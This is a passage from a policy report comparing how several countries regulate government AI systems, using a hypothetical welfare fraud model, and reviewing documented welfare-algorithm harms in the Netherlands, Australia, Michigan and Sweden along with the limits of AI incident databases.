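The public can read an inventory entry, but the memorandum doesn't generally require the agency to tell each claimant about the score. The Biden administration's earlier memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, a claimant probably couldn't sue over a missing impact assessment alone, though she could challenge the loss of her benefit under ordinary law.

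### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, which avoids the American argument about whether a system's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. It also covers assessments that feed into a decision, so a score that selects people for investigation counts. Like the American memorandum, it doesn't bind other levels of government, including the provinces, which run most social assistance.

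The department classifies the model by filling in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. Some questions add points for risk, such as whether the clients are vulnerable or whether a decision is hard to reverse. Others give credit for precautions, such as testing for bias. The raw risk score, as a share of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Share of maximum risk score |
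|---|---:|
| I | 0–25% |
| II | 26–50% |
| III | 51–75% |
| IV | 76–100% |

If the department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. Suppose, for simplicity, that the maximum is 200 points for risk and 50 for precautions, and that the fraud model scores 110 for risk, which is 55%, or Level III. The model stays at Level III if the department earns 39 points for precautions, but with 40 points, exactly 80%, the risk score falls to 93.5 (110 × 0.85), which is about 47%, or Level II.

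A single point can decide whether a system falls under Level II or Level III. Unlike Level II, Level III requires a human to make the final decision and the head of the department to approve the system. The discount sensibly rewards departments for taking precautions, but officials who can see how the points work may also be tempted to look for one more precaution to claim in order to lower the score.

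The directive's openness makes up for some of this. According to the OECD, departments must complete the assessment before deployment and publish the results. From Level II upwards, a qualified expert must also review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. An outsider could therefore see that the fraud model reached Level II by a single point, but could not learn this from a British or American entry.

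Canada also requires departments to tell clients about the automation and how to object, and to explain decisions to them, with stricter duties at higher levels. Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can demand corrections and managers can face discipline, but there are no fines comparable to the EU's.

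### Britain

In central government, the fraud model would need a public record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard because it significantly influences decisions about people. If a council used the same model for its own housing support, a public record would be recommended but not required.

The standard doesn't require anyone to approve the model. A senior official in the department is responsible for the record. The department must update the record after a substantive change, such as adding a dataset, but Pi and colleagues point out that the department decides what is substantive and has no deadline. It can also leave out details that it could withhold from a freedom of information request. For a fraud model, these would probably include the factors that raise a score, because a fraudster could use them to avoid attention, although they are also what an honest claimant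 would most want to know.

The department should also follow the AI Playbook, government guidance from February 2025 that is not legally binding. The OECD lists the Playbook's ten principles, which include using AI lawfully and having "meaningful human control at the right stage". The Playbook also sensibly advises officials to consider whether AI is the best solution.

Britain's binding limits come from general legislation, so a table that listed only AI rules would make the country look almost unregulated. Data protection law would require an impact assessment for a model like this one, and the data protection regulator can order an organisation to stop processing people's data. Equality law requires public bodies to consider whether their policies could discriminate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it hadn't done enough to check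 whether its facial recognition software was biased.

### China

China's best-known AI rules would not cover the welfare agency's model. Pi and colleagues explain that companies must file an algorithm if their service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". A score that only welfare officials see has neither. But the company behind a chatbot on the agency's website would need a registration.

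In October 2025 the internet regulator and the state planning agency issued guidelines on large AI models in government. They treat these models as assistants to officials, call for checks on the models' output and warn against exposing secret information. They also encourage lower levels of government to share systems instead of each building its own. But the guidelines are about large models, and a statistical system for scoring housing claimants may not count as one.

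The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies more clearly. It covers state bodies as well as companies and requires an internal impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data for automated decisions. People can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and they can refuse a decision that a computer makes alone. Because investigators are involved, the right to refuse probably would not apply, as can happen under European data protection law.

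No rule seems to require the agency to publish anything about the model. If the agency breaks the data law, a higher authority or the data regulator can order it to fix the problem, and the officials responsible can face discipline. Enforcement therefore happens mostly inside the state, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it happens.

### The five approaches side by side

The table assumes that a national body runs the fraud model and that investigators make the final decisions. The EU column describes the rules that will apply to new systems from December 2027.

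| | EU | United States | Canada | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI rules cover it? | Very likely, as high-risk | Probably, as high-impact | Yes | Yes, but only for transparency | Probably not; data law applies |
| Who classifies it? | Supplier | Agency | Department, by questionnaire | Department decides if it is in scope | No risk class |
| What must happen first? | Supplier's compliance check; agency's rights assessment | Testing and impact assessment | Impact assessment; expert review from Level II | Data protection assessment | Internal data protection assessment |
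| What is public? | Database entry with summary of assessment | Inventory entry | Assessment results and expert review | Transparency record | Nothing required |
| Who can stop it? | Agency or national authority | Agency | Department or Treasury Board | Department, data regulator or court | Agency or higher authority |
| What can a claimant demand? | Notice; explanation of a harmful decision | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | Notice, explanation and a way to object | Rights under data protection law | Explanation of a decision with major effects |
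| What follows a breach? | Correction; fines on public bodies vary by country | Agency must stop using it | Correction; possible discipline | No penalty under the standard | Correction; possible discipline |

In every country with a risk category, whoever classifies the model first has the same incentive to call it low-risk that Dutch public bodies have with their own systems. The EU reduces this problem by letting an outside authority challenge the supplier, and Canada does so with published answers that anyone can check. The American agency's decision faces less outside scrutiny than either, unless an inspector general reviews it.

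### Australia, Japan and South Korea

Australia requires each agency to publish a transparency statement about its overall use of AI. The statement can cover tools that don't fit neatly into a list, but it may include nothing specific about a fraud model. The government also tested a draft impact assessment with 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024. The OECD reports that the government made the assessment compulsory for certain uses about a year later. More governments should probably test safety forms on volunteer agencies before requiring them, since few do so now.

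Japan relies on named officials, and in 2025 it set up a council of chief AI officers. Each ministry must keep a list of its AI systems and report it regularly to the Digital Agency, which coordinates government technology. The agency can then notice when several ministries have bought the same faulty product. The public benefits only indirectly, because reporting a list to the agency does not make it public.

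South Korea uses the government's buying power to encourage impact assessments. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats AI used in official decisions on who qualifies for public services as high-impact. A company that is unsure whether its system falls into this category can ask the science ministry to confirm it. Public bodies must give priority to high-impact products that have gone through an impact assessment. The welfare agency could still buy a fraud model without one, but a supplier with a completed assessment would have an advantage.

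### How common are these safeguards?

The OECD found that 14 of the 36 member countries it surveyed (39%) require a risk assessment before deployment, 12 (33%) have internal committees that review AI, and 11 (31%) audit systems after deployment. The survey data end in 2024 and leave out the United States, so these figures don't reflect M-25-21 or the Australian, Japanese and Korean changes of 2025 and 2026.

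The published totals don't show how many countries have all three checks or how many have none. At most 11 have all three, because only 11 carry out audits. The number with none could be anywhere from 0, if the checks are spread widely across countries, to 22, if they are concentrated in the same ones.

Thirty countries have softer measures such as guidelines and principles, 25 have formal requirements, and 19 have both. Some of the formal requirements come from general data protection law and contain little about AI. Of the 30 countries with an AI oversight or advisory body, 27 have one that writes procedural guidance.

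The OECD suggests that checks before deployment may be more popular because they fit into existing approval and purchasing procedures. An official can attach an assessment to the contract and do no further checks. But the fraud model could get worse a year later, for example if rents rise and many more honest people move house. Only monitoring or a later audit would catch that. The OECD also warns of "audit washing", in which a weak audit gives people false confidence.

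EU law alone is likely to raise the 39% figure sharply. EU members make up 21 of the 36 countries in the survey, so at least 58% should have a formal requirement for some systems from December 2027. But many existing systems in those countries won't have to comply until August 2030, so a researcher comparing the OECD's figures from before and after 2027 could easily mistake the new legal duty for a sudden improvement in practice.

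### Rules about suppliers

Governments also try to make AI safer by controlling whose products their staff can use. No country in the OECD survey bans generative AI from government altogether, but some restrict particular products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2025, Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices.

Governments that ban DeepSeek mainly cite data security. Its app sends what people type to servers in China, where the law can require companies to help the intelligence services. If a welfare official pasted a claimant's file into the app, the claimant's address, income and medical history would leave the country. China's government has objected that such bans turn trade and technology into political issues.

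A ban on DeepSeek's app is easier to justify than a ban on its models. DeepSeek publishes the models' weights, the trained numbers that make them work, so a ministry can run a model on its own computers without sending anything to China. The OECD notes that governments may prefer such models because they give more control over data. A model run locally could still have biases or security flaws that are hard to find, but a ministry should test for those in any company's model.

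The US government acted against Anthropic, an American AI company, for a very different reason. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software. GovExec found that Anthropic's model Claude appears 25 times in the federal inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

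The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use AI it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a private company shouldn't be able to veto military decisions. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Anthropic replied that current AI is too unreliable for weapons that choose targets without human involvement, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. It also challenged the government's measures in court as unlawful retaliation.

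Even someone who accepts the Pentagon's argument about weapons could object to applying the order to civilian agencies. A health department that uses Claude to summarise documents has no part in the dispute, but it still has to find a replacement. The department can learn little from its tests of the old model about how the new one will fail, so a quick switch could make a civilian service less safe for a while. Other suppliers may also conclude that they could lose all their federal business if they put safety limits in their contracts.

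The restrictions on DeepSeek and the order against Anthropic affect which company supplies the software, but neither would reduce the number of honest people on the welfare agency's list. Contract terms could do more for them. The agency could insist on seeing how the model weighs each factor, keeping the model's logs and hearing about every update before it takes effect. Many agencies would need help negotiating these terms, but only 21 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey offer central support for buying AI.

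## Known harms, and why open countries record more of them

The welfare agency in that comparison is fictional, but agencies in the Netherlands, Australia, Michigan and Sweden have used software to look for benefit fraud or overpayments. All four wrongly accused or investigated some claimants. These cases are unusually well documented because someone in each place obtained records, so they are better evidence of how harm happens than of where it is most common.

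### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office stopped many parents' childcare benefit and demanded back everything they had ever received, sometimes over a tiny mistake, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a missing signature on the contract with the childcare provider. A family that had received €10,000 a year for three years could owe €30,000.

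AI was only part of this. In 2013 the tax office introduced a risk model that helped choose which applications officials would check. The model treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, according to the AI Incident Database's *Dutch families* page, and other notes in the database call it a self-learning "black box". But it was officials and judges who demanded full repayment, and they had read the law that way for years before the model existed. A more accurate model would have picked out different parents, who would have received the same ruinous bills.

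The usual estimate is that tens of thousands of parents were victims, but nobody has a reliable count. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal emails, reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. Each received €30,000 or more, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). That is at least €600 million in total. A count of compensated parents would include these 20,000 and miss any victims who never applied.

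Figures for the number of children taken into care also conflict. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) gave 3,104, while another Dutch News article from the same month gave over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home if the tax office had not pursued their parents.

The scandal became public in 2018, mostly through parents' lawyers, a few members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*, a parliamentary inquiry that began in 2020 found that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned. Many parents have since received money, but some losses are harder to repair. Of 722 families who had asked for help after their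 children were taken into care, 30 had won longer visits by early 2024.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple division, not AI. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, calls this "income averaging".

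Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. A department that averages her income over the year will count A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the department will calculate that it overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, when she actually owes nothing.

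The department raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people, according to the Australian Senate report *Accountability and justice*. That is an average of about A$4,000 each. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 but does not explain who is included.

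Public criticism in Australia was heavy by the end of 2016, but the department kept using averaging until November 2019. By then the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected the method many times and several oversight bodies had held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish those first-level decisions and the department generally did not appeal against them, so each ruling helped one person without stopping the scheme.

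A Federal Court case ended the Robodebt scheme. The government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission, which started only in 2022, heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A later investigation found that 12 public servants, including two former heads of the department, had breached the code of conduct, according to the broadcaster SBS.

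### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From 2013 to 2015, a system called MiDAS automatically decided that people claiming unemployment benefits in Michigan had committed fraud. The state later admitted that no human had checked these decisions and that it had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The state also took money from people's wages and tax refunds. When staff later reviewed about 22,000 of the decisions, they found no fraud in 93% of them. MiDAS seems to have worked mainly by matching records under fixed rules, so many definitions of AI would exclude it.

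The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Claimants exposed the system mainly by suing. A settlement in early 2017 changed the procedure, and the state stopped collecting the debts, as Hector (2017) reported for Michigan Public. A second lawsuit, filed in 2015, ended with a $20 million settlement that a judge approved in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that it covered about 3,000 people, so the average was roughly $6,700 per person before legal fees.

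The judge called this a "100 percent settlement or better" for the people the lawyers could represent under limits set by the state's Supreme Court, but they make up only 7.5% of the 40,000 people. Some of the others had already received refunds, some had never lost any money, and a few presumably had committed fraud, so it is unclear how many deserved compensation and didn't get it.

### Sweden's risk scores

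Of the four cases, Sweden's is the clearest example of machine learning, but its harm is the hardest to measure. The social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, has given applicants risk scores since at least 2013, according to Amnesty International. One model covered the benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. The agency sent the applicants with the highest scores to investigators who look for deliberate fraud.

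Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes how the non-profit newsroom and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet tested this model on 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group makes the test possible because it shows how often different groups, such as men and women, make mistakes when no model has singled them out.

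Women in the random group made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistakes, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. The model treated them better by another measure, since its flags were 1.2 times as likely to be correct for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background. Governments often prefer that measure because it shows how often investigations find something, but it is a poor guide to how many innocent people are investigated.

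The agency's own fairness test was easy to pass. A group failed the first step only if its share of those selected was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. Men were about 44% of the random sample, so their share could fall almost to 22%, with the model selecting three and a half times as many women as men, before anyone had to look further.

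Försäkringskassan replied that being selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. It defended its secrecy as a way to stop fraudsters from evading detection. But when it estimates fraud, it counts any application with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate fraud, which covers nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes. With a threshold of four days, the share falls to about 6%.

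In June 2025 the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry that cited the Lighthouse article (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency answered in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been legal (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

| | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan | Sweden |
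|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it AI? | Partly | No | Probably not | Yes |
| People harmed | Tens of thousands; disputed | 433,000 to over 500,000 | Perhaps 40,000 | Unknown |
| Period | 2004–2019 | 2015–2019 | 2013–2015 | By 2013 to 2025 |
| Who exposed it | Lawyers, reporters and members of parliament | Claimants and their lawyers | Claimants and their lawyers | A supervisory agency, then reporters |
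| Main remedy | Compensation | Debts cancelled; class action | Refunds; $20 million settlement | Model withdrawn |

### How the harm came to light

Court cases ended Robodebt and won money for people in Michigan, but they depend on claimants who can find a lawyer and wait for years. Courts can also side with the government. A second Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that the judiciary had offered citizens no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

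Auditors and supervisory agencies can find a problem much earlier because they see internal data. Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to score people. In 2018 ISF, the agency that supervises social insurance, reported that the model "does not pass for equal treatment". Försäkringskassan disputed ISF's method and went on scoring people, and ISF evidently couldn't make it change the model.

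Data protection authorities have that power, but in these cases they acted late. The Dutch authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021, three years after the scandal became public. IMY closed its case once the model was out of use, which saved effort but left other Swedish agencies without a ruling to follow and parents without a finding they could use in a claim.

Parliamentary inquiries and royal commissions produced the fullest accounts. Both can question ministers and obtain their documents, but governments and parliaments tend to set them up only when a scandal is already well known. Leaks can reveal what officials had known much earlier. A lawyer at the Dutch tax office wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had wronged parents and should compensate them, but the public learned of the memo only in 2020.

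Reporters can bring one institution's findings to another's attention, although they can't force either to act. ISF's 2018 report led Lighthouse to request the data behind it, the resulting article prompted IMY's inquiry, and the agency dropped the model soon after the inquiry began. The timing suggests a connection, although the agency may have had other reasons. If ISF had refused to release the data, its finding might not have led to an inquiry.

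Błażej Kuźniacki, a legal scholar quoted by the University of Amsterdam (2023), argues that the Netherlands may be ahead of other countries because its childcare scandal was exposed. He has a point, since a country where nobody could have uncovered the scandal would now have a cleaner record. But the Dutch took about 14 years to expose it, so the case is weak evidence of good detection.

### More than 100 requests for documents

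Lighthouse's wider investigation shows how much access varies between governments. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes over 100 freedom-of-information requests that the group made in a dozen countries for the code, training data and models behind welfare risk scores. The published stories cover the Netherlands, Denmark, France, Serbia, Spain and Sweden, according to Access Info (2024), which campaigns for access to official documents.

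Lighthouse contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city's model used 315 facts about each of some 30,000 welfare recipients, including how long their last relationship had lasted, and about 1,000 people a year faced an investigation as a result. According to the Pulitzer Center, Rotterdam at first left out the file containing the trained model, then handed it over when it faced possible court action.

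Sweden was by far the least transparent of nine countries, despite having one of the world's oldest access laws. As a test, the reporters asked Försäkringskassan for figures it had already published in its annual reports, and it told them the figures were confidential. Yet ISF, working under the same law, released the dataset that Försäkringskassan had refused to provide. Access can evidently differ as much between two offices in one country as between two countries.

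According to Civio, the organisation that brought the case, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity. The judges rejected national security and intellectual property as absolute bars to disclosure.

The reporters adapted these requests to each country and pushed harder in some places than others, so the requests were not a controlled experiment. The replies also allowed different kinds of tests. In the Netherlands and France, Lighthouse could run the models but couldn't see whether the people they flagged had done anything wrong. In Sweden it had the results of investigations, without access to the model. This evidence therefore can't show whether Rotterdam's model was fairer than Sweden's.

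Rotterdam became internationally known for a discriminatory algorithm largely because it was open. Lighthouse says it chose the city because it cooperated, not because its system was unusual. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer welfare model is also well documented because the city let reporters follow it. The cities that refused to cooperate may have had worse models but avoided a scandal.

### Why the more dangerous country can look safer

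A simple formula describes the problem:

recorded harms = number of systems × harm rate × chance of discovery

Here the harm rate is the share of systems that seriously harm people. Suppose two countries each have 100 systems.

| | Harm rate | Harmful systems | Chance of discovery | Recorded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Country A | 10% | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Country B | 20% | 20 | 20% | 4 |

Suppose country A has 10 harmful AI systems and discovers 60% of them, while country B has 20 and discovers 20%. A records 6 cases and B records 4, so B looks safer despite having twice as many harmful systems. B would look worse than A only if it discovered more than 30% of its harmful systems. A researcher who knew the discovery rates could correct the figures by dividing each country's recorded cases by its rate, but nobody knows these rates for any real country.

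*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that must happen before a harm appears in a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach somebody who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. The chances of these steps multiply, so if each succeeds 80% of the time, about 26% of harms are recorded. If each succeeds half the time, under 2% are. Modest differences at every step can therefore make one country's harms about 17 times as visible as another's.

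In most countries, the public has little chance of learning that a government AI system exists. Only 18% of the countries in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) require disclosure of such systems, the lowest result for any of the index's indicators.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, as epidemiologists do with a disease. They tried this with American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm. They roughly estimate that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total tripled to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about a third.

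They also argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because a bias that stays the same largely cancels out. This favours comparing a country with its own past rather than with its neighbours. But the bias doesn't cancel out when the discovery rate changes. If Country B passed a disclosure law that raised its discovery rate from 20% to 60%, its recorded cases would triple from 4 to 12 even though nobody suffered more harm.

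### What incident databases count

Researchers who want international figures usually use one of two collections. The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218. The OECD also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

Volunteers submit cases to the AIID, mostly news articles they happen to have read, and editors review them. By 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The AIID's most common sources were British and American outlets such as the Guardian and the New York Times. A third collection, AIAAIC, records incidents by country: 46.9% came from the United States and 2.3% from India, which has about four times as many people.

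The OECD's automated monitor takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and uses language models to identify which clusters describe an incident (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). It covers far more news than volunteers can read, but it still depends on the press. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. Until then, the monitor will miss a finding like ISF's unless the press reports it.

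The automated method also creates duplicates, because the monitor collects articles about an event for four days and may treat later ones as a new event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three remained.

Neither collection handles government cases well. The AIID treats the entire Dutch childcare scandal as one incident, with six reports. Michigan's system is also one incident, with 14 reports, including the Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023). The Dutch scandal brought down a government but has fewer than half as many reports, probably because most of the coverage was in Dutch. A single rejected claim can also count as one incident. The main example in the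 AIID's *Brazil's Social Security AI Tool Is Allegedly Rejecting Complex Claims Improperly* is a former sugarcane worker whom the benefits app allegedly recorded as a man.

The AIID also lists the Dutch tax authority among those the scandal harmed, although it was the one that harmed the parents. The OECD's labels can be just as muddled. OECD's *AI Audit by Turkish Social Security Agency Cancels 650,000 Pensions for Fraud* (2026) classifies the Turkish case as an incident because AI led to "the cancellation of fraudulent retirements", which its machine-written explanation calls a violation of rights. The entry gives no error rate, so readers can't tell whether the audit succeeded or was a larger failure than Michigan's. If every cancellation was correct, it is hard to see whom the system harmed, but if 1% were wrong, 6,500 people lost a pension they were entitled to.

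Recent studies of these databases describe similar gaps. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 AIID incidents and concluded that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. They think it is more useful for studying how companies, governments and the public react to failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which uses 1,901 incidents to check companies' disclosures, warns that press-based databases give too much weight to large English-speaking organisations. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied incidents involving children and found that slow harms rarely produce a single event to report. The same is probably true of welfare, where the press is unlikely to report that a family gave up on a benefit after a third request for documents.

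The number of incidents in the OECD's monitor keeps growing, but it has stayed stable as a share of all AI events in the news, according to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026). That could mean that AI is causing harm at a steady rate as its use spreads, or equally that the monitor mostly tracks how much the press writes about AI.

### Generative AI in government

The best-known government failures involving generative AI are quite different from the four welfare cases. In 2024 reporters found that New York City's business chatbot was telling employers they could do illegal things, such as take a share of their workers' tips. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The report contained invented references.

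Outsiders caught both errors because they could check the public text. They would be much less likely to catch a faulty summary of an applicant's medical reports, because even the applicant would see only the refusal. The known cases therefore probably overstate the share of harms that come from embarrassing public text. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) sensibly advises public bodies not to dismiss harms because the data are incomplete, and not to claim more certainty than the data allow.

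### A record of zero

Many countries have few or no recorded government incidents, and this is weak evidence that their systems are safe. If each system's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of recording nothing at all is:

(1 − harm rate × chance of discovery)ⁿ

where n is the number of systems. Take a country with 20 systems, a harm rate of 20% and a 5% chance of discovery. About four of its systems harm people, but the chance that none of them appears in the records is 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

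A record of no harms is more informative if a country has many systems and detects harms well. If it has 100 systems and no recorded harm, the harm rate multiplied by the chance of discovery is very unlikely to be above 3%. If the country discovers 60% of harms, its harm rate is probably no higher than 5%. If it discovers 5% of them, the harm rate could be as high as 60%. If it discovers 3% or fewer, the empty record rules out almost nothing.

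A government that wants credit for a clean record can look for errors instead of waiting for complaints. If an independent auditor re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and found that none had wrongly deprived anyone of a benefit, the true rate of such errors would very likely be below 0.3%. This would be much better evidence than a database with no recorded harms, provided that the auditor could see the full files and contact the people concerned. Försäkringskassan already draws random samples of this size to look for parents' mistakes and could check the same files for its own errors.

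## Whether national policy makes government AI safer

Checks of this kind would show directly whether people are safer under one country's rules than another's, but most governments have no such figures. The case for national policy has to rest on an argument instead, and the argument needs four premises:

1. National rules differ in substance.
2. The rules change what public bodies do.
3. The changed practice reduces harm.
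4. Delay, evasion and unapproved use of AI do not cancel the gain.

Countries' rules do differ. For example, a welfare agency with a fraud model would have to publish an impact assessment in Canada, but probably nothing in China. The other three premises are much less certain. Someone who is 70% confident in each, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 34% confident that all three hold.

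### Whether rules change practice

Lithuania's national auditors surveyed 163 public bodies and looked more closely at the 22 that were running AI projects. According to the summary in EUROSAI's report, 18 of the 22 did not identify or assess their AI's risks. None did an impact assessment or had a plan to reduce the risks, and only one had a set process for recording where its data came from. The bodies accepted that the risks were relevant but said they had no methods for managing them. Nineteen said they lacked national guidance.

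Lithuania had no specific requirements for keeping AI secure, so the finding is consistent with the idea that officials mostly do only what rules require. But all 22 bodies worked under the same national rules, and without a comparison group that had to assess AI risks, there is no way to tell what a requirement would have changed. The bodies were also subject to EU data protection law, which requires an assessment for risky uses of personal data. Perhaps none of the projects needed one. If some did and the bodies ignored the law, another law might not have helped.

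Latvia also lacked an AI strategy and a legal framework, but its auditors found that 62% of the institutions that used AI or planned to had assessed the risk of bias and other ethical problems, or were planning to. However, the survey counted plans as well as actual assessments, and it left out local government, which the Lithuanian survey included. Differences in the survey questions probably explain more of the gap between 0% and 62% than differences in what officials did.

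American procurement offers better evidence that a firm requirement matters. The White House budget office told agencies to share what they learned from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department, were not ready to do so because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect those lessons. All four agencies agreed to change those policies, so a later audit could check whether the requirement worked.

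Officials can also ignore a requirement. The Canadian province of Ontario has a directive that calls for risk assessments and testing on representative data. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province chose suppliers of AI scribes, which write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Evaluators noticed errors, including invented information, in the notes from most of the approved vendors' systems. Five of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted the threat and privacy assessments that the tender required. The province also failed to follow up on gaps in the test reports for a face-recognition service, whose vendor had tested it on a small and unrepresentative sample.

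Canada's federal government has required algorithmic impact assessments since 2019, with 65 questions on risk and 41 on precautions, according to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one assessment had been completed, by the Treasury Board, which issued the rule. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, lists employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the federal police among the bodies that had since completed assessments.

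An immigration lawyer uses the published answers to understand how software may have influenced decisions about clients, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The government has also kept revising the rule, and the Treasury Board's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. This is evidence of compliance and some openness, but evidence of safety would be a count of wrong decisions before and after an assessment. Das and colleagues note that the effect of impact assessments depends on institutions' incentives and how they carry them out.

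Britain's departments have also published far more records since registration became compulsory, but that doesn't show whether they run a tool more carefully after publishing a record of it.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Finding out whether safeguards reduce harm requires measuring what happens to people with and without them. Amsterdam came unusually close to doing this. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and it later gave reporters several versions of the model and data on its results. The main accounts are the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and a technical analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

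The city had a good reason to try the model, because more than half of its investigations of applicants found nothing wrong, and an investigation can mean a late payment, a demand for bank statements or an unannounced home visit. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. They projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

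Smart Check scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid facts, such as postcodes, that can stand in for ethnicity.

The city followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI. It carried out data-protection and human-rights assessments, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

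The Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop. It argued in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate. The city continued after removing some of the data the council had objected to, including age.

#### Testing for bias

Whether the model was fair depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

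| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
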